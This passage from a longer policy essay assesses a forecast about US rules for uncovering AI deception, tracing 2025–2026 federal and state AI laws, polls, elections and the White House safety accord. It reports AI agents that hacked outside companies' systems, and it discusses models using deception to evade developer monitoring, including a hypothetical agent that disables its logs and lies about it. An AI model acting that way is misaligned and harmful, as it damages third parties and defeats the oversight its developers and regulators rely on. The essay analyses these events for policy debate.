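On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order. Three days later he issued a replacement, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), whose stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI. The new order also directed his advisers to look for anything done under Biden's order that might hinder the new policy, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025).

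The revocation ended companies' duty to report to the federal government under the order. It also removed the clause on models that evade human control through deception, a capability that the security think tank CNAS (2023) had identified as a national security risk.

This is probably the clearest evidence against Barnett. He had expected rules to become stricter as AI became more capable, but between 2023 and 2025 AI became much more capable and federal rules became weaker. The LessWrong critic who had suspected that the trend might reverse was right about federal policy. In Barnett's defence, executive orders are unusually easy to reverse, and the United States will hold two more presidential elections before 2035. But if one election can undo the response, the response depends on who wins elections as well as on how dangerous AI looks.

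The next international summit, in Paris in February 2025, showed a similar change of mood. The French hosts called it the AI Action Summit, dropping "Safety" from the name Britain had used at Bletchley. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. These changes did not remove any binding rules, because the Bletchley summit had not created any. Barnett and his supporters had treated the enthusiasm of November 2023 as the start of a trend, and the changes mainly weaken that inference, because one of their best examples had faded in 15 months.

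The most important fight in Congress was over whether states could regulate AI at all. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, until 2035, the deadline of Barnett's deception forecast. Federal action that overrides state laws or stops states from passing them is called preemption. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision.

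Many of the ban's opponents were worried about children online, musicians' rights or the independence of the states, and voting to let states legislate is much easier than voting for a law, so the size of the vote is limited evidence of support for AI safety. Congress passed no safety rules for powerful models that year. By early December, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025) gave a 1% chance that Congress would enact substantive AI regulation before January. Still, the vote let states keep legislating, which was the only way Americans were getting any binding rules.

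### California tries again

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener turned their recommendations into SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. They must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees who manage such risk for reporting serious dangers. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a model. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a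 risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it.

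According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lawmakers weakened the draft law to satisfy opponents. They dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. The committee called the result "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. Some supporters of SB 1047 had predicted the opposite, warning the industry that if it killed their moderate bill, the next one would be much worse for it.

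Barnett can claim SB 53 as a modest start of the kind he recommended, and California had no such law a year earlier. But the law largely turns promises that companies had already made into legal duties, as Wiener's office acknowledged. This is useful, especially if a company later wants to break its promises, but it is not yet good evidence that a government will make AI companies do something they strongly oppose.

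### New York and the December order

On 11 December 2025 Trump used an executive order to pursue part of what the Senate had refused him. The order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 stayed in force. The order may still discourage other states from passing AI laws, particularly states that need the broadband money.

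New York Governor Kathy Hochul still signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act eight days later. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), the two states were now in effect setting the country's safety rules, because Congress had not agreed on any.

But Hochul had insisted on replacing most of the bill. City & State New York (2025) reported that her opening offer was almost a copy of SB 53, and the legislature agreed to use the Californian text as its base. The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, covers the same kinds of company as SB 53 and has mostly the same requirements, but it is stricter in a few places. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points to a new office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules, and to a 72-hour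 deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original bill. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

In both California and New York, the legislature passed an ambitious bill, but the governor accepted only a mild version. The New York office is the most promising detail for Barnett's forecast, because a regulator with rule-making power can tighten the requirements without a new law.

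### Did these laws come about by default?

In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, and their sponsorship is on the public record. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. The first is the political arm of the organisation that published the 2023 statement on extinction. Encode Justice is a youth movement concerned with AI, and Economic Security California Action is a progressive economic group that wanted a public computing cluster. SB 53 had the same sponsors, except that the Secure AI Project, which also campaigns on severe risks from AI, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

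The community's influence began before the sponsors' work. Wiener got the idea for SB 1047 after attending San Francisco "A.I. salons", where researchers and activists discussed AI's future, according to a New York Times report that Astral Codex Ten quotes. Someone worried about AI risk had also explained it to him in person.

New York's record is less direct because the formal sponsors of bills there are legislators. But the final RAISE Act took most of its text from SB 53, and so built on the work of SB 53's sponsors.

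These laws cannot count as a response by default in Barnett's sense, because the AI risk community did most of its work on them after his post. His best reply would be that politicians were already receptive to the advocates' case. California's Senate passed SB 53 by 37–0, and a few small organisations could hardly have produced that vote if politicians had been hostile or indifferent.

In his veto message, Newsom said he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI in the previous 30 days, and he mentioned deepfakes, misinformation and privacy among the legislature's concerns. This suggests that California would have regulated AI heavily without the AI risk community. It is much more doubtful that the state would have regulated loss of control, because both bills on that subject had sponsors from the community. This supports the readers who had said the same about Biden's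 order.

### Has the deception forecast come true?

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, one of which explicitly involves deception. The other three require that somebody has already been harmed: stolen or altered model weights that lead to death or injury, a loss of control that does the same, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. A model's use of "deceptive techniques" to get around its developer's controls or monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, as long as it demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended RAISE Act, defines critical safety incidents the same way.

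Officials came to worry about deception, as Barnett had expected. When legislators weakened the rest of SB 53, they narrowed other kinds of reportable incident to cases of actual harm, but they still required companies to report deception even if it had not yet hurt anyone.

Barnett forecast requirements for *uncovering* deception, but a duty to report incidents doesn't require companies to look for them. If an AI agent switches off the logs of its own activity and then lies about it, the company must tell California within 15 days only if its monitoring catches this and the behaviour shows a serious enough risk. If nobody checks, the company has nothing to report. New York's reporting period can start slightly earlier, once a company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, but somebody must still have noticed. Both states require smaller frontier developers to report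 incidents, but their million-dollar penalties apply only to large ones.

The exception for tests is sensible, since companies would be less willing to test for deception if every case they found counted as an incident. But the best evidence of deception may therefore never appear in an incident report. Some of it could still reach the public through the risk assessment summaries that large developers must publish.

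SB 53 comes closest to requiring tests in its rules for risk plans. A large developer must describe how it assesses and manages the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also follow its plan, so a company that promises to test for deception is legally required to do so, but the company decides what to promise. The Assembly committee said explicitly that SB 53 sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risk. A company could meet that requirement with shallow tests.

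All of Barnett's examples were active methods of investigation. Neither state requires any of them or anything equivalent, so on a fair reading the forecast has not yet come true. SB 1047 would have come a little closer because it required testing, although for dangerous abilities rather than deception. The European code's requirement to guard against models that deceive their testers best matches Barnett's description, but it applies outside the jurisdiction his forecast covered.

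If a state passed a proper testing requirement, it would probably satisfy Barnett's forecast, because he wrote of regulations adopted "in the United States" and did not say they had to be federal. A state law could also have much of the practical effect of a federal one, since several of the leading developers have their headquarters in California. But a state law would be more vulnerable. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and Barnett's forecast could come true as worded through a law that Congress or a court later set aside.

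In February 2026, Manifold traders still put the chance that the US would adopt "mechanisms for uncovering AI deception" before 2035, as the title of Barnett's question words it, at 82%. That is towards the top of his original range of 60–90%. Traders put the chance of a federal AI safety law or executive order in 2026 at only 23%. Both figures come from the list of related questions on Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*.

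Forecasters on Metaculus, a similar site, were less confident that stricter rules would come. As of June 2026, they gave a 45% chance on the question *Mandatory GCR-focused evals for AI systems*, which asked whether the US would require accredited bodies to evaluate some AI systems for globally catastrophic risks before 2035. On a related question, they gave a 35% chance of mandatory federal safety checks before 20 January 2029.

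The 82% and 45% figures have the same deadline and are compatible, because a law can require a company to look for deception without letting outsiders check. If both figures are right, there is at least a 37% chance (82% − 45%) that the US will require companies to look for deception but won't let outsiders check. Barnett would then win his bet, but the public would still depend on AI companies to examine their own models.

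## Public alarm and government action in 2026

Barnett expected society to respond more strongly as AI became more capable and people had more reason to fear losing control of it. This was hard to test in 2023, because AI had done little visible harm. It was easier to test by the end of 2026, when AI systems were far more capable, some had broken into other companies' computers, and most Americans thought the technology was developing too fast.

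### The summer's breaches

That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had gone rogue and hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). One victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* traces the year's push for AI safety to that breach. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a late-September New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders.

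The breaches were close to the warning shot that many in the AI risk community had been expecting. Their cause was also clear, since the companies said that their own agents were responsible, whereas COVID's uncertain origin weakened it as a warning about laboratories. But the breaches did not prove deceptive alignment, because an agent can break into a computer simply to finish the task it was given.

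The heads of some leading AI companies called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Trump resisted because he feared China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and a law firm sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face breach. They argued that OpenAI had violated the state's computer-crime law and could not defend itself by saying that the AI had acted on its own. If a court agrees, AI companies will have a strong legal reason to control their agents, even without new legislation.

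### What Americans were afraid of

The AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, after the breaches. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll a week earlier, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development.

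Worry was already common before the summer. In a January Fox News survey, 59% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported 63% in February, and YouGov (2026) reported 71% in early May. Small differences between these figures mean little, because the questions differed and Pew let people answer "not sure", which 16% did. Still, these polls show no jump after the breaches.

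Some stronger forms of worry seem to have grown. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in mid-September that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

Barnett's prediction was specifically about the fear of losing control of AI. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers. This is probably the best polling evidence for Barnett's prediction. But respondents could call every goal important, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. When people had to rank their concerns in a 2025 poll by Seismic, extinction came last in every demographic group, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. That poll came before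 the breaches, so the ranking may have changed.

People worried more about jobs and electricity costs. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reported for Gallup that 27% of workers feared technology could make their own jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. In one poll that RealClearPolling describes, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, while 21% named job losses.

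These worries could easily lead to regulation that does nothing about losing control of AI. A ban on new data centres might slow AI a little, but it would not require anyone to test a model for deception. Advocates disagree about whether to campaign on such issues. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres are "symptoms" of a few unaccountable executives and investors gaining enormous power. He thought the AI safety community would be left out of future laws unless it allied with people who care about those symptoms. The commentator Anton Leicht feared that a movement that took on so many issues would drop existential risk when legislators began to bargain.

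They disagree about tactics, but both assume that rules against the most serious risks need someone to push for them, whereas Barnett had thought such rules would come by default.

### Whether a backlash had arrived

In 2023 one of Barnett's critics proposed forecasting whether 10% of Americans would consider AI the most important issue in 2028. When a Fox poll in April 2026 asked people to name their top concern in their own words, fewer than 1% mentioned AI, according to Saunders in *AIPolitics 15*. The same month, only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues in the midterm elections, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Just before the vote, the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran ranked highest among voters' concerns, according to Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026).

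The political scientist Andy Hall concluded in May that Americans were anxious about AI but that no political backlash had begun. According to Saunders, Hall expected a backlash if unemployment rose by about two percentage points and people had a clear story blaming AI. In the past, the party in power had typically lost about one point of the vote when unemployment rose by one point. The writer Matt Yglesias thought that campaigns against data centres were much like local opposition to other large building projects. Saunders agreed that job losses had not yet produced a backlash, but thought that hostility to AI had already become a recognisable political force.

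Others thought a strong response would come eventually. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire predicted that AI policy would be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, while admitting that most Americans would find this absurd. Artificial Futures' *Artificial Debates* predicted that an opportunistic political movement would campaign to ban AI altogether, because "ban it" is an easier message than careful regulation.

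The elections on 3 November gave the first real evidence. Data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue, according to exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities opposed having one built in their community. Most of these opponents voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby and still voted for their own party. Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping them. That anger can't have been the whole explanation, since the president's party usually loses seats in midterms and voters had more pressing complaints. Hall had expected unemployment to turn anxiety about AI into votes, but electricity bills and data centre construction seem to have done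 so first.

The AI industry's election spending had poor results. White (2026) calculates in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto and AI groups together spent $250 million, and that most of the money they spent in competitive races backed losers. About $170 million of the total came from the crypto industry, so it is less informative about AI than it seems. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI groups supported lost. Public First, a rival of the industry's main group, Leading the Future, called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

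*Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reported on election day that affiliates of the two groups had spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but that their advertisements largely avoided AI. Voters who saw advertisements about other issues were not delivering a verdict on AI safety. One exception was Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, who called AI the most important issue and wanted a ban on superintelligence, but he also tied AI explicitly to jobs and the cost of living.

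The elections also did not settle which party would lead on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. A politician in either party could still take up the issue.

### What Washington did

At the start of 2026, the federal government was still trying to limit AI regulation. In March the White House published a national framework for AI policy. According to McGuire, it focused on preempting state rules while supporting targeted federal measures to protect children. McGuire called the result "near-zero federal regulation".

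The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, however, had completed more than 40 evaluations since 2024 and had tested models from all five leading laboratories with their safeguards reduced or switched off, according to Saunders. The testing looks rather like what Barnett had in mind, but the centre published nothing about its findings, and companies had no legal obligation to hold back a dangerous model.

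The US government may also have once forced an AI company to restrict its models. A background note in Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* (2026) describes an emergency order of 12 June, in which the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreigners' access to two new models. The department worried that users could get around the models' safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic withdrew both models from all its customers. An AI wrote the note, so it deserves some caution. If it is accurate, the government could act quickly and forcefully under existing laws, but the order applied only to one company's products.

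Some senators wanted general rules. Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed an AI Safety Board and mandatory access to models 45 days before their release. John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a "kill switch" bill. Objections in the Senate stopped both. The bills are modest evidence for Barnett's forecast because members of both parties were now proposing binding rules on powerful AI, but they also show how easily such proposals fail.

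On 29 September Trump met technology executives and announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed. It is one page long and sets out four layers of checks:

- technical controls on what models can do, including measures to stop them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team to monitor the models' safety;
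- independent auditors, who assess whether AI systems are working as their designers intended;
- a committee of independent board members to review the company's progress.

The accord has no penalties, and it mentions future "laws or regulations" without specifying them. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The heads of Anthropic and Meta, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

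The accord originally had no dates either. On 3 December the White House announced that each company would form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. The companies are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold their first board reviews by then. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the commitments are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

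By early December, the federal government had not adopted a binding rule for the most powerful models. Trump still opposed legislation, and Duball said Congress was at an impasse. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that technological advances had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". In June, traders on Manifold had given a 35% chance that the government would adopt a binding rule for such models by the end of the year.

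### What states, foreign governments and companies did

States did more than Congress, but mostly about risks other than catastrophic ones. Duball reports that state legislatures were concentrating on chatbots and automated decisions about people. According to McGuire, state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, including some that would have required safety tests or stopped the construction of data centres. Introducing a bill is easy, so the number is better evidence of interest than of regulation. SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York remained the main state laws on catastrophic risk, and the New York law had not yet taken effect.

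Eight state attorneys general also used existing law to sue OpenAI on 14 October, following Florida's suit in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They alleged that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although the chatbot encouraged delusions and sometimes assisted with suicide or violence. OpenAI replied that it had built strong protections for young users. The suits could lead to heavy penalties, but they concern harm to individual users rather than loss of control.

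The EU's AI Act already set binding rules, and fines for breaking them were due to become possible in August. Britain had no equivalent, though its public seems to have wanted one. Artificial Futures cites a survey of nearly 3,000 British adults in which 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and only 10% had confidence in voluntary guidelines.

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted this. The delay shows that a leading company will slow down for safety without a law requiring it, but the benefit may be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

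### Did the government respond?

A supporter of Barnett can make a good case from these events. Trump had revoked Biden's order, tried to stop states from regulating AI and argued that safety rules would help China, so his government seemed the most likely of any to ignore AI risk. Yet within months of the first serious breaches, he signed the accord, which calls for independent checks on whether AI systems do what their designers intend. California's legislators had dropped independent audits from SB 53, so on this point the accord goes further than the state's law. Nine weeks after the accord, Trump's officials added deadlines. This matches Barnett's recommendation of modest commitments that become firmer as evidence comes in, and it is hard to explain if politicians don't care about losing control of AI.

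A sceptic can reply that the breaches were about as clear a warning as anyone could hope for without a disaster, and that they led to a page of promises. The companies choose their own auditors, and nobody can fine a company for ignoring their findings. Most Americans thought AI companies had done too little to prevent harm, and the government responded by asking those companies to police themselves. Soares predicted something close to this when he argued that warning shots would not change much.

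The comparison with 2023 is worse for Barnett's forecast. By December 2026 AI was far more capable and more dangerous, but nothing had replaced the reporting requirements in Biden's 2023 order. Barnett wanted policy judged against the AI capabilities of the time, and by that standard binding federal policy had fallen further behind.

The new Congress probably won't change this quickly, because Trump can veto bills and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. But he changed course in September without any change in Congress, and another serious incident could lead him to do so again. Barnett's forecast also runs until 2035.

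### The complaint that policy was overcorrecting

Dean Ball, who had advised Trump's White House on AI in 2025, complained in June that policy was overcorrecting, which echoes Barnett's worry about hasty rules. If Manifold's account is right, the June order against Anthropic shows how haste could do harm, since a concern about foreigners' access led to every customer losing access to two models.

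The complaint looks weak as a description of the whole year, because the federal government ended 2026 without a general rule for powerful models. It is more persuasive as a warning about the future. McGuire argues that the longer politicians put off serious policy, the more likely they are to produce "a hastily designed reaction to a crisis", which could fail to protect people and still badly damage the American AI industry. Barnett had used a similar fear to argue against broad public campaigns for regulation, while McGuire uses it to argue for passing careful laws before the crisis comes.
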